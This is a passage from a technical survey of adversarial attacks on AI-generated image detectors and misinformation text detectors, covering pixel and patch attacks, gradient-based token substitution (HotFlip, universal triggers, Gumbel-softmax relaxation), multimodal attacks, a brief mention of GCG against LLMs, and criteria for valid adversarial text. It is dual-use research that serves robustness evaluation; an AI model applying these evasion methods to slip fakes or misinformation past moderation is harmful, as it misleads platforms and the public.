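With the patch and the latent-space pattern, the attacker doesn't have to compute a new change for every picture. The patch is a visible square of 24 by 24 pixels, which Carlini and Farid optimised on 5,000 other pictures and pasted onto each test picture. For the latent-space attack they used StyleGAN, a generator that takes one list of numbers for broad features such as pose and another for details such as freckles. They found a single setting of the second list that made the generated faces pass as real, whatever the first list contained. These faces looked as realistic as ordinary ones, but were not identical to those StyleGAN would otherwise have made.

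For the last attack, Carlini and Farid trained their own, smaller network on ProGAN images. It was a mediocre detector, with an AUC of 0.85, but they could compute its gradients and use it as a surrogate for the target. Images that reduced the surrogate's AUC to 0.003 also reduced the target's to 0.22. The attack therefore transferred from one detector to the other, though one success is little evidence of how often transfer works. The attackers also knew which generator had produced the target's training images and used the same one to train the surrogate.

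Saving the picture to a file erased the smallest adversarial changes. A change with $\|r\|_2 = 0.02$ cut the share of fakes the detector caught to 50%, at a threshold that flagged 5% of real pictures, and a change of 0.1 cut it to 0.1%. Spread evenly over the picture's 150,528 numbers, the 0.02 change alters each by about 0.00005, or about 1/76 of one 8-bit level. Saving at 8 bits per channel rounds every number to the nearest level, and Carlini and Farid found that this rounding undid the attack, even in a lossless format.

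They therefore limited each change to one full level and tried to change as few pixels as possible. They searched for a set of changes that fooled the detector, restored the pixels that had changed least, kept those pixels fixed and searched again. Changing 1% of the pixels got half of the fakes past the detector, and changing 4% got 89.7% past it. The altered images could still fool the detector after JPEG compression. An evaluation that never saves its adversarial examples could easily include attacks that would fail once the images were saved.

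Carlini and Farid had to change just under 7% of the pixels in real pictures to get half of them flagged as fake, compared with 1% of the pixels in fake pictures to get half of those past the detector. They found this somewhat surprising. It is bad news for moderation, since people who spread fakes need the detector to miss them, which is the easier error to cause.

*Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) later gave some support for this asymmetry. A PGD attack with a limit of 0.01 got 7,937 of 8,000 synthetic pictures past a detector but got only 2,391 of 8,000 real ones flagged. When the limit rose to 0.05, every synthetic picture passed, but the number of real pictures flagged fell to 1,508. This number should not fall in a well-run attack, because a larger limit still permits every smaller change. The real pictures may therefore have been easier to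 attack than these counts suggest.

**Compression and blur as a test of robustness.** Wang and colleagues included blurred and compressed pictures in their detector's training, and its AUC stayed above 0.94 when Carlini and Farid blurred and compressed the test pictures. This robustness gave almost no protection when gradients were used to choose which pixel values to change by a single level. Compression and blur alter a picture in the same way regardless of the detector, so robustness to them shows little about the few directions of change to which a particular detector is most sensitive.

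Carlini and Farid also averaged the changes that fooled the detector across 2,000 pictures. The average had a regular pattern aligned with the 8-by-8-pixel blocks used in JPEG compression. They suspected, but did not confirm, that the detector had learned a trace of JPEG compression from its training data. An attack can thus help engineers find out what a detector depends on. In *Nearly Solved?*, Levy and Liebmann (2024) saw something similar in a small student project, where an attack on a detector that scores 9-by-9-pixel patches left a visible 9-by-9 grid.

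They did not claim that forgers would work this way. Someone who needs a fake profile photo can use any face, and would have to try ten on average to get one past a detector that catches 90% of fakes. A forger also doesn't have to keep changes invisible. Hou, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Evading DeepFake Detectors via Adversarial Statistical Consistency*, used gradients to adjust exposure, blur and noise together, so that the statistics of fake faces came closer to those of real ones.

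### Newer detectors under white-box attack

Many detectors since 2020 have used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions on 400 million pairs. Engineers train a small classifier on the list of numbers that CLIP computes for a picture. These detectors are better at detecting images from generators that were not in their training data, so they might also have been harder to attack.

De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024) attacked four CNN detectors and four based on CLIP in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*. They used 1,000 real pictures and 1,000 from latent diffusion models, which had largely replaced GANs. Three attacks that computed a separate change for each picture succeeded every time on all eight detectors. A single pattern added to every picture succeeded more than 70% of the time. Attacks on the CNNs mostly altered fine detail,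 whereas attacks on the CLIP detectors altered coarser structure, and few adversarial examples made for one family fooled the other.

The largest test is in *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), which describes a dataset of the same name. Eddoubi and colleagues attacked seven detectors on real pictures and pictures from four text-to-image models, including three versions of Stable Diffusion. Without an attack, the detectors had AUCs between 0.73 and 0.99. Under white-box PGD with a limit of 16/255, five fell to 0.00 and the other two to 0.03 and 0.05. With a limit of 8/255, none stayed above 0.03. Carlini and Farid altered only the fakes, but Eddoubi and colleagues also altered the real pictures, which lowers the AUC faster.

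Their control experiment helps show that the gradient, and not simply damage to the picture, caused the drop in AUC. Random noise within the same limits reduced the AUC by 10% to 16% on average. Attacks computed on the other six detectors, without access to the one being tested, reduced it by 65% to 87%.

Some of these changes are too large to assume that people would miss them. Eddoubi and colleagues compared the released pictures with the originals using SSIM, an index of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. It averaged 0.85 at a limit of 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. They decline to call the changes imperceptible. The results at 8/255 are better evidence for an unnoticeable attack than those at the higher limits, but SSIM alone cannot establish whether people would notice the changes.

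RAID contains 216,000 adversarial images, which Eddoubi and colleagues computed against all seven detectors at once so that engineers could test other detectors without running an attack. They caution that a detector that fails on these images is not robust, but one that does well may still be fooled by an attack that uses its own gradients.

The generators behind RAID's main results date from 2022 and 2023. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, used pictures from Midjourney v5, Flux.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. They also tested a different kind of detector, which has no trained classifier. Latent diffusion models contain an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a picture into a shorter code and rebuilds it. The detector runs a picture through the autoencoder and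 measures the error

$$\Delta(x) = d\big(x, \mathrm{AE}(x)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{AE}(x)$ is the rebuilt picture and $d$ is a measure of visual difference. An autoencoder rebuilds pictures from its own generator more accurately than photographs, so a low error suggests a fake.

The attacker only has to raise the reconstruction error. Both the autoencoder and the distance have gradients, and anyone who makes a fake with an open model already has the autoencoder. Demchenko and colleagues point out that this gives the attacker nearly white-box access without any leak. They altered only the fakes, and all three detectors they tested were at or below chance once the perturbation limit reached 3/255 or 4/255. The study used only 300 synthetic and 100 real pictures, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the weakness follows from how these detectors work.

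Training can still help. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) rebuilt one CLIP detector, UnivFD, on a version of CLIP that other researchers had trained to give stable outputs under attack. Under PGD with a limit of 8/255, the rebuilt detector had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.001 for the original. Without an attack, the rebuilt detector did somewhat worse, with an AUC of 0.84 compared with 0.91. Mavali and colleagues present this as a first demonstration rather than a finished defence.

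### After compression and resizing

Platforms usually shrink and compress pictures on upload, possibly before the detector scores them. JPEG compression represents each block of pixels as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and discards much of the fine detail, which contains many adversarial changes. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a study of changes that protect personal photos from misuse by image generators, reports that this compression can remove up to 80% of the protective signal.

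Mavali and colleagues measured how much of an attack's effect on a detector remains after the pictures are processed. Their 1,500 pictures included synthetic ones from Stable Diffusion 1.4, GPT-4o and a collection of images that people had mistaken for photographs. Their "medium" processing shrinks a picture to 75% of its size and saves it at JPEG quality 50. Their "high" processing blurs it, halves its size, saves it at quality 20 and adds noise. The table gives the average AUC of four detectors. To attack each detector, the attacker used the other three to compute changes to the pictures, limited to 8/255.

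| Attack | No processing | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Gradients averaged over three detectors | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| The same, with random resizing at each step | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

Medium processing weakens the first attack but has little effect on the second. This is probably because random resizing during the search favours changes that still work when the picture's size changes, as Mavali and colleagues hypothesise. Under high processing, the first attack again reduces detection to chance level, but compression, blur and noise cause more of the drop than the attack does. They lower the AUC from 0.88 to 0.67 on their own, and the attack lowers it further to 0.50.

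Fewer results exist for attackers who have the target's own gradients. In the experiment with UnivFD, PGD apparently used that detector's gradients, since UnivFD's AUC fell to 0.001, far lower than when PGD used any other detector's gradients. Medium processing raised the AUC to 0.34, and high processing raised it to 0.59. A plain white-box attack can therefore lose much of its effectiveness when images are uploaded, more than the attack with random resizing lost without access to the target.

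An evaluator can close that gap by including the processing in the optimisation. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a fixed-size attack on twelve detectors at once, which applies a simulated JPEG step at quality 80 before each gradient computation so that the gradient accounts for compression. If a test runs PGD without such a step and compresses the images afterwards, the result may depend more on the attack's design than on the detector's robustness.

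How much compression helps also depends on the detector. Eddoubi and colleagues computed the changes on other detectors at 16/255, then saved the attacked pictures at JPEG quality 75. Compression reduced the relative fall in AUC from 87–98% to 45–67% for the detectors based on CLIP, but hardly changed it for the CNNs. This is odd because De Rosa and colleagues found that attacks on CNNs work through fine detail, which JPEG removes first, and the reason is unclear. Part of each fall measured after compression comes from the compression itself, because the comparison is with uncompressed, unattacked pictures.

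Demchenko and colleagues found that light compression (quality 90) made reconstruction-based detectors slightly better at detecting attacked fakes. Heavier compression cancelled this benefit because it made the detectors worse at telling any fake from a real picture. In *DailyBench* (2026), which includes pictures from recent generators such as FLUX.2 and GPT-Image 2, compression alone weakened many detectors. The most robust had an accuracy of 82% on FLUX.2 pictures at quality 50.

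Changes to a picture's content survive compression better than changes to its pixels. In *TIGA* (2026), only 29% of pictures altered with PGD still passed as real after compression at quality 30. The paper's method steers the generator as it makes the picture, so the change becomes part of the content. 97% of these pictures still passed, even at quality 10. Carlini and Farid's latent-space attack used a similar idea. *WildFakeToolBench* (2026) tests six detectors without gradients, using ordinary editing operations collected from public forums and tutorials.

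All of these figures for uploads come from simulations. Mavali and colleagues explain that tests on live platforms would generally break the terms of service and would be hard to repeat, since platforms can change their compression. The simulations also differ in how heavily they process images. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) imitates a social network by shrinking images to 70–100% of their size and saving them at quality 70 to 100, which is much gentler than Mavali and colleagues' medium setting. A plain PGD attack would probably survive gentler processing better.

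## Gradient attacks on text detectors

An attacker can make a small change to an image, such as darkening a pixel by 3%, and still have a valid image. Words are discrete, with no valid values between them, so attacks on text need other ways to use the gradient.

A text detector first splits a post into **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's **embedding**, a list of numbers, in a table. Everything after the lookup is arithmetic, so a white-box attacker can compute how the loss changes with each number in an embedding. But a person writing a post can only choose among the embeddings in the table.

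Suppose that embeddings have just two numbers and that one word of a false post is at (1, 0). This time the attacker wants to lower the loss for the label "credible", which for a detector with two labels has the same effect as raising the loss for the correct label. If the gradient of this loss at the word is (0.5, −1.0), subtracting 0.1 times the gradient leads to (0.95, 0.10). If the nearest other word is at (0.8, 0.2), the original word is still the closest to the new point. Rounding to the closest word therefore undoes the attack, just as saving a file undid the smallest changes in Carlini and Farid's pictures.

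Larger steps do reach other words, though often not useful ones. In *TEXTBUGGER*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) tested this on three film-review classifiers by moving the embeddings one step along the gradient and then taking the nearest real words. This changed the classification in 25% to 41% of cases, compared with less than 3% when they changed random words. The gradient therefore contains useful information, but attackers have found better ways to use it.

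### Estimating the effect of each replacement

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, start from the replacements that exist and use the gradient to estimate what each would do to the loss. If the old token has the embedding $e_{\text{old}}$ and the new one $e_{\text{new}}$, the estimated change is

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla_{e_{\text{old}}} L.$$

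The first factor is the change from the old token to the new one, and the second is the gradient of the loss at the old token. Ranking every replacement at every position in the text takes only one forward pass to compute the score and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

In the toy example, let the candidates be at (0.2, 0.4) and (1.2, −0.5). The estimates are

$$(-0.8)(0.5) + (0.4)(-1.0) = -0.8, \qquad (0.2)(0.5) + (-0.5)(-1.0) = +0.6.$$

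The attacker wants a lower loss for "credible" and therefore chooses the first candidate.

The estimate assumes the slope is constant between the old word and the new one. That is reasonable for a pixel that changes by one level, but word embeddings can be far apart. Suppose the loss curves upwards, so the true change is the estimate plus 1.25 times the squared distance between the two embeddings. The table adds the nearby word at (0.8, 0.2) as a third candidate.

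| Candidate | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4) | −0.80 | +0.20 |
| (1.2, −0.5) | +0.60 | +0.96 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | −0.30 | −0.20 |

The word with the best estimate would make the post look less credible, while the nearby word helps despite its weaker estimate. An attacker can catch such mistakes by running the detector on the changed text. Testing the two most promising candidates takes two forward passes, whereas a whole vocabulary might take 30,000.

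Each replacement changes the gradients for the surrounding words, so Ebrahimi and colleagues recompute them after every change, which also shows whether the verdict has flipped. They use a beam search, which keeps several partly changed versions of the text at each step so that one bad early choice doesn't ruin the attack. With $b$ versions and up to $r$ changes, the search needs about $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Trying every possible change at every step would take about $br \times L \times |V|$ forward passes, where $L$ is the length of the text and $|V|$ is the number of possible characters or words. For a 300-character post with 100 possible characters, 10 versions and 30 changes, the search needs about 300 forward and 300 backward passes instead of 9 million forward passes.

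Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a classifier that processes text character by character and sorts news articles into four topics. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the label of a sentence about Soweto's hundredth birthday from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). The attack could change up to 10% of an article's characters but needed only 4.18% on average. On more than 90% of articles, it gave the classifier at least 90% confidence in the wrong topic. Crowd workers' median accuracy fell only from 87.49% on the original articles to 85.71% on the altered ones.

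Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried replacing whole words to fool a word-based sentiment classifier. Their rules were strict: each new word had to be close to the old one in embedding space and belong to the same part of speech. With one or two replacements per sentence, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences that the classifier had originally got right. The gradient still ranked every word in the vocabulary, but few high-ranking words met the rules. A word-level attack with a much higher success rate may simply have looser rules, so readers need to know which replacements the evaluator allowed.

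The same study's adversarial training results are another reason to work with real tokens. When Ebrahimi and colleagues retrained their character-based classifier on attacked articles, HotFlip's success rate fell from 98.16% to 69.32%. When they instead trained it with adversarial noise added to the embeddings, which does not correspond to any actual text, the rate fell only to 87.43%.

### One phrase for many texts

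HotFlip finds a separate set of changes for each text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, look for a single phrase that produces the wrong label when someone adds it to almost any text. They call such a phrase a universal trigger. It minimises the average loss for the label that the attacker wants,

$$\min_{t} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(\tilde{y}, f(t; x))\big],$$

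where $t$ is the trigger, $x$ a text from the dataset, $\tilde{y}$ the wanted label and $f(t; x)$ the classifier's output for the text with the trigger in front.

The search starts with a meaningless phrase such as "the the the". At each step, it adds the current phrase to a batch of texts, computes the gradient at each word of the phrase, and averages over the batch. It then uses the averaged gradient in HotFlip's formula to rank replacements, and runs the classifier on the best few to check which actually lowers the loss. This repeats until the phrase stops improving.

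Averaging can favour a word that is not the best choice for any one text. For example, suppose three false posts have gradients (0.5, −1.0), (0.3, −0.8) and (−0.5, −0.6) at a trigger word currently at (1, 0). The average gradient is (0.1, −0.8). Replacing the trigger word with the one at (0.2, 0.4) gives estimated changes of −0.80, −0.56 and +0.16 for the three posts, an average of −0.40. A word at (1.1, 0.7) gives −0.65, −0.53 and −0.47, an average of −0.55. This second word is slightly worse for the first two posts but is the better trigger because it also works on the third.

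Wallace and colleagues tested the method on a classifier of film reviews, excluding words that express an opinion from the triggers. Placing the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive reviews cut accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%. Accuracy fell to 46% with a one-word trigger and to 13% with a ten-word trigger, though longer triggers are easier to notice.

They also attacked models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The verifier in a fact-checking detector has much the same task. When they added "nobody" to second sentences that followed from the first, one model labeled 99.43% of them contradictions. But adding "nobody" can change what a sentence claims, so the new label may be correct. Triggers against fact-checking models have the same problem. The words that worked matched known biases in the training data, so triggers are useful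 for finding shortcuts a model has learned.

The attacker needs white-box access only to search for the phrase. Anyone can then paste it into a text without knowing anything about the model. Wallace and colleagues mention adding a sentence to a fake news article as a possible use, but they did not test a misinformation detector. Le and colleagues' comment-based attack leaves the article itself unchanged.

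The phrases are usually gibberish, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple rules can detect them. For example, a detector's operator could flag text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes effective triggers that looked natural to people, which makes them harder to filter. But even a natural phrase becomes conspicuous once it appears in hundreds of unrelated posts.

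### Optimising probabilities instead of words

An attacker can also treat the choice of words as continuous during the search, then convert the result back to real words at the end. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen et al., 2018) applied a version of this idea to text classifiers. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles et al., 2021) developed it into a general attack on transformers, the family of models that includes BERT and today's LLMs.

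Guo and colleagues give each position in the text a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Instead of one token's embedding, the detector receives the weighted average

$$e(\pi) = \sum_j \pi_j \, e_j,$$

where $\pi_j$ is the probability of token $j$ and $e_j$ its embedding. The probabilities can change by tiny amounts, so the attacker can follow the gradient in small steps. The first step relies on the same information as HotFlip, since the slope of the loss with respect to $\pi_j$ is $e_j \cdot \nabla_e L$. The later steps use fresh gradients and can therefore pick up the curvature that HotFlip's estimate misses.

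A weighted average can fool the detector even when no real word would. In the toy example, mixing 60% of the old word with 40% of the word at (0.2, 0.4) lowers the loss by 0.16, but using the second word alone raises it by 0.20. An attacker who optimised the mixture would seem to succeed but would have no text to post.

Guo and colleagues reduce this problem with the Gumbel-softmax, a way of drawing random mixtures that are close to single tokens:

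$$\tilde{\pi}_j = \frac{\exp\big((\theta_j + g_j)/T\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\theta_v + g_v)/T\big)}.$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the number the attacker adjusts for token $j$, $g_j$ is random noise and $T$ is the temperature. The noise makes different draws favour different tokens, and a low temperature puts nearly all the weight on one token. For example, if two tokens have $\theta$ values of 2 and 1 and there is no noise, a temperature of 1 splits the weight 73% to 27%, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the first token more than 99.99%. The loss for a low-temperature draw is therefore close to the loss for a real text.

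The attacker then minimises the sum

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(e(\tilde{\pi})\big)\big] + \lambda_{\text{lm}} \, \mathrm{NLL}(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{\text{sim}} \, \rho(x, \tilde{\pi}).$$

The first term falls as the target model moves towards a wrong label. The second uses a language model to penalise unlikely sequences of words. The third penalises loss of meaning by comparing the tokens of the original and the new text in their contexts. The two $\lambda$ values set the weight of each penalty. After 100 rounds of optimisation, the attacker draws up to 100 actual texts and stops at the first one that the model misclassifies. The attacker has to check each text because some can fail even when the optimisation succeeds.

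In tests on 1,000 texts per dataset, the attack by Guo and colleagues cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on news topics and from 93.0% to 3.0% on film reviews. BERT-ATTACK, which needs only the model's output scores, reduced accuracy to 10.6% on the same news model. Guo and colleagues say their attack takes about 20 seconds per text, roughly as long as BERT-ATTACK.

The penalties do make the text more readable. Without the fluency penalty, one altered news item contained fragments such as "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". With the penalty, the item was mostly grammatical, but "talks with Turkey" had become "talks with Barcelona". The story, which was about Turkey and the European Union, may still belong under world news, so it can count as an adversarial example for a topic classifier. But the same edit would make a true report false, which changes the correct label for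 a misinformation detector. In another example, "no assigned value" became "varying assigned value", which removed the contradiction the model was supposed to find. The third term penalizes such edits but doesn't rule them out.

The method can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. It also chooses tokens directly, but a detector receives text and may split it into different tokens. For example, the tokens "jui" and "cy" form the word "juicy", which the detector's tokenizer may split into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues measured accuracy after splitting the text again, and found that the mismatch affected about 2% of tokens and rarely undid the attack. The language model that judges fluency must also use the same tokens as the target, so they had to train one for BERT. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022)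 instead applies the Gumbel-softmax to pieces of words and penalizes changes in a word's appearance and length.

### Ranking words by their gradient

The simplest approach uses the gradient only to decide which words to change. Li and colleagues' TextBugger ranks words by how strongly the score for the correct label depends on each one. Starting with the most important word, it generates several misspellings and near-synonyms, runs the classifier on each version and keeps the one that lowers the score most. The attack succeeds when the predicted label changes and fails if the text's similarity to the original drops below a set limit.

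TextBugger flipped the verdict in 80% to 95% of the film reviews, depending on the classifier and the dataset, and changed about 4% to 10% of the words. The method that takes a gradient step and then picks the nearest word succeeded in at most 41% of cases. Part of the difference must come from the changes each method is allowed to make, because TextBugger can misspell a word so that it no longer appears in the classifier's vocabulary, which the other method cannot do.

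Ranking words by gradient can be misleading because a gradient measures the effect of moving a word's embedding slightly, whereas a misspelling may replace the embedding completely. TextBugger reduces this problem by testing every candidate replacement with a forward pass, but it may still change the wrong words first.

White-box access also matters less here than for the other methods. An attacker who sees only scores can rank words by deleting each one in turn and measuring how much the score falls. For a 200-word article, this takes 200 forward passes, compared with one forward and one backward pass for the gradient. The rest of the attack is the same. Researchers still use gradients to rank words. *Breaking BERT* (Subedi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses them to choose which words to replace in attacks on a BERT sentiment classifier for tweets.

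### What the four methods cost and guarantee

| Method | What the gradient does | Main cost | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Estimates the effect of every replacement | A forward and a backward pass per version at each step | Whether the estimate holds for distant words |
| Universal trigger | Estimates the average effect over many texts | One long search for many texts | Whether the phrase works on a new text and looks natural |
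| Continuous relaxation | Adjusts probabilities for all tokens together | About 100 rounds through three models for each text | Whether a real text drawn at the end succeeds |
| Word ranking | Chooses which words to change first | One gradient, then a forward pass per candidate | Whether better combinations exist |

An evaluator can confirm that one of these attacks succeeded by running the target detector on the finished text. A failed attack is harder to interpret, since none of the methods tries every allowed combination of changes. If 20 words in a post each have five acceptable synonyms, the post has $6^{20}$ possible versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. An evaluator who finds no adversarial example after a few thousand forward passes has shown only that the search failed, and the detector's robust accuracy may be lower than measured.

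The four studies' results do not allow a fair ranking of the methods, because the target models and allowed changes differ. The most useful comparison is between Guo and colleagues' attack and BERT-ATTACK, which were tested on the same news classifier. Guo and colleagues' attack combined gradients with a better search and left accuracy about 8 percentage points lower, but BERT-ATTACK flipped most of the verdicts without gradients. Przybyła and colleagues tested attacks that use only a misinformation detector's scores, and found that none succeeded on every item and many left the text suspiciously malformed.

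Gradients can also be nearly useless. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack on LLMs, works much like the search for a universal trigger. It uses the gradient to propose replacement tokens, then tests them with forward passes. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) compares GCG with the same search without the gradient, against an LLM trained to ignore malicious instructions hidden in its input. With equal numbers of steps and candidates, GCG did not do significantly better. The result concerns one defence, but it is a good reason to include a gradient-free search in any white-box test. If both searches do equally well, the evaluator has learned little from access to the parameters.

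### Detectors that read text and images together

Many false posts combine a caption with a picture, and an attacker can change either. In *Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested five detectors that take both as input, using posts from Twitter and Weibo, a Chinese social network. The detectors process text in different ways, two of them with BERT, but all five process images with VGG19, an image-recognition network that anyone can download.

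For the image attacks, Chen and colleagues paired 1,000 altered pictures with the original texts. They used the one-step sign method from the three-pixel example, a 50-step version of PGD, and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that flips the detector's prediction. For the text attacks, they paired 1,000 altered texts with the original pictures. The white-box text attack was HotFlip, which they ran only on the Twitter posts and limited to changing 10% of the characters.

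Every detector had an accuracy above 70% before the attacks. The image attacks reduced it to about 30%, well below the 50% that guessing would achieve on equal numbers of true and false posts. The text attacks reduced it by less than 10 points. The paper's introduction gives a different figure for accuracy under attack, "near to 40%", but by either figure the image attacks reduced accuracy much more than the text attacks did.

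Chen and colleagues conclude that someone spreading fake news would do better to attack the image. Another of their experiments suggests why. They replaced the text or image of each post with one from the opposite class, always from the same news event. Replacing the text made little difference to the detectors' predictions, but accuracy fell to 6.44% when they combined fake texts with images from real news. If replacing the entire text hardly matters, changing 10% of its characters cannot matter much either. HotFlip's small effect is therefore better evidence that these detectors made little use of the text than that their text processing was robust.

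The strongest attacks may have changed the images visibly. Chen and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible, but their largest limit was 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about 25/255, more than the 16/255 limit at which Eddoubi and colleagues measured an average similarity of only 0.63. Changes within the smallest limit, 0.01 (about 2.5/255), are much harder to see. Chen and colleagues report almost the same accuracy at every limit they tried, so the weakness doesn't depend on large changes.

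They also report that shrinking the attacked pictures to 224 by 224 pixels greatly improved accuracy. But they say that all five detectors already shrink pictures to that size before processing them. Accuracy may therefore have improved because the attack ignored this step.

In one example from Chen and colleagues, the detector still caught a fake post when only its picture or only its text was altered, but missed it when both were. *VLDBench Evaluating Multimodal Disinformation with Regulatory Alignment* (2025) reports a similar pattern for newer models that process pictures and text together. The F1 of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, an open model from Meta, was 72.45% before any change. It fell by 2.0 points when the text was altered, by 2.8 when the picture was altered and by 10.2 when both were. The combined loss is about twice the sum of the separate ones, so testing each input separately can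 underestimate the risk. These were standard alterations, apparently made without gradients, and a white-box attack might lower F1 further.

Newer models have a component similar to the image network shared by the five older detectors. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that needs the parameters of only the part that processes images. The attacker changes a picture until this part represents it like a different picture, so the rest of the model describes the wrong thing. In one example, the model mistook a military tank for an ambulance. Nasr and colleagues had the same kind of partial access to Gmail's malware defences. The paper doesn't test misinformation detectors, but a detector built on one of these models would contain the same exposed component.

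### Detectors based on large language models

Most of the results above come from models that are small or old by 2026 standards. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run a gradient attack on an LLM-based text misinformation detector. The closest test is in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), which uses GCG to attack language models fine-tuned to detect spam or classify film reviews. GCG appends a string of tokens optimised separately for each text, which makes the attack stronger than a universal trigger. Spam detection is fairly similar to misinformation detection because both separate harmful messages from ordinary ones, but a meaningless string at the end of a message is easier to notice than a changed word within it.

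Research on misinformation detectors has moved towards having LLMs rewrite whole texts. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) uses LLM-written text to attack the detectors in BODEGA, two of which are versions of Gemma. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) has LLMs change the sentiment of news articles. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) studies rewriting by LLM agents that cannot see inside the system they attack. Earlier tests, such as *How Vulnerable Are Automatic Fake News Detection Methods to Adversarial Attacks?* (Koenders, Schneider and colleagues, 2021), applied a general toolkit of published text attacks to fake-news detectors.

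One reason for the change is that many detectors now have several components. *Toward a Safer Web* (2025) argues that replacing tokens using gradients or scores does not work well against such systems, and instead translates or summarises claims, using only the detector's yes-or-no decisions. It cites earlier work for the point about token replacement, so it is not independent evidence for that point. Gradients are nevertheless difficult to use in these systems. When a detector selects five documents from a search, or one agent passes a written summary to another, a small change in the input usually has no effect until the selection or wording suddenly changes, so the gradient through that step is zero or undefined. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), a survey by Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, the attacker may alter the claim, the evidence or both, and the claim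 and evidence enter the system at different points.

Rewriting a text with an LLM can also make changes that replacing one token at a time rarely would, such as reordering sentences or changing the tone. It doesn't require access to the detector's parameters and can produce fluent text, so it is closer to what a real attacker would do. But the rewrites are guesses at what might fool the detector, so their failure is weak evidence that a better search would also fail.

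An LLM that gives the verdict itself avoids the problem of several components. If its parameters are public, an evaluator can compute its gradients as for BERT, though this takes more compute. The Gemma detectors in BODEGA would be obvious candidates for this test, because gradient-free attacks did better against them than against BERT on fact checking.

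## When a changed text is still the same misinformation

Running the target detector on an altered text shows whether the verdict flipped, but not whether the text is still misinformation. Some edits, such as Guo and colleagues' swap of Turkey for Barcelona, also change the correct label.

### Four conditions

Przybyła and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants to cause panic with the headline "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" If a filter blocks it, the attacker might replace "approaching" with "coming". The new headline is still false, so its label stays the same. Its message also stays the same, because readers would still believe that dust is on its way. The headline is readable, and nothing in it suggests that someone reworded it to get past a filter.

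Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, propose a similar list: the changed text should keep the original meaning, be grammatical, differ in only a few characters and not arouse suspicion. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, use two broader conditions. A text is valid if people give it the same label as the original, and natural if they believe a person wrote it.

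A text's label and message usually change together, but an edit can change one without the other. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label. Propaganda detectors face a similar problem, because their labels depend on how a sentence makes its point. Removing "the hysteria of" from the sentence about the Trump administration would leave its claim about Russia unchanged, but the correct label might become "no propaganda".

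An added negation usually breaks both conditions. If no dust is approaching, the attacker's "No radioactive dust approaching" is a true denial of the rumour, and a detector that passes it has made no mistake.

Changed numbers need more care because they can change whether a claim is true or what message it conveys. In one of BODEGA's fact-checking examples, BERT-ATTACK changed "1986" to "1987" in the claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is a 1986 film. The evidence still gave 1986, so the correct verdict became "refuted". When the original claim is false, a new number often leaves it false. Suppose a post falsely says that the dust will arrive in six hours. "Seven hours" would be just as false and just as alarming. "Six thousand hours" would also be false, so the label would still be correct, but the post would no longer convey an urgent threat because the dust would be about eight months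 away.

The hardest case is a claim that someone has softened until it is true. "Radioactive dust can spread after a fire at a nuclear plant" is correct in general, so a detector that passes it makes no error by the formal definition. Yet a reader who sees it during a fire may draw the conclusion the attacker wanted. Wright (2022), in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, argues that true-or-false verdicts miss such subtle changes, which are common in science journalism. He proposes finding texts that discuss the same information and measuring how it changes between them. An evaluator could use the same idea to record softened claims separately, instead of counting them as successful attacks or discarding them.

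### When the trigger word is a negation

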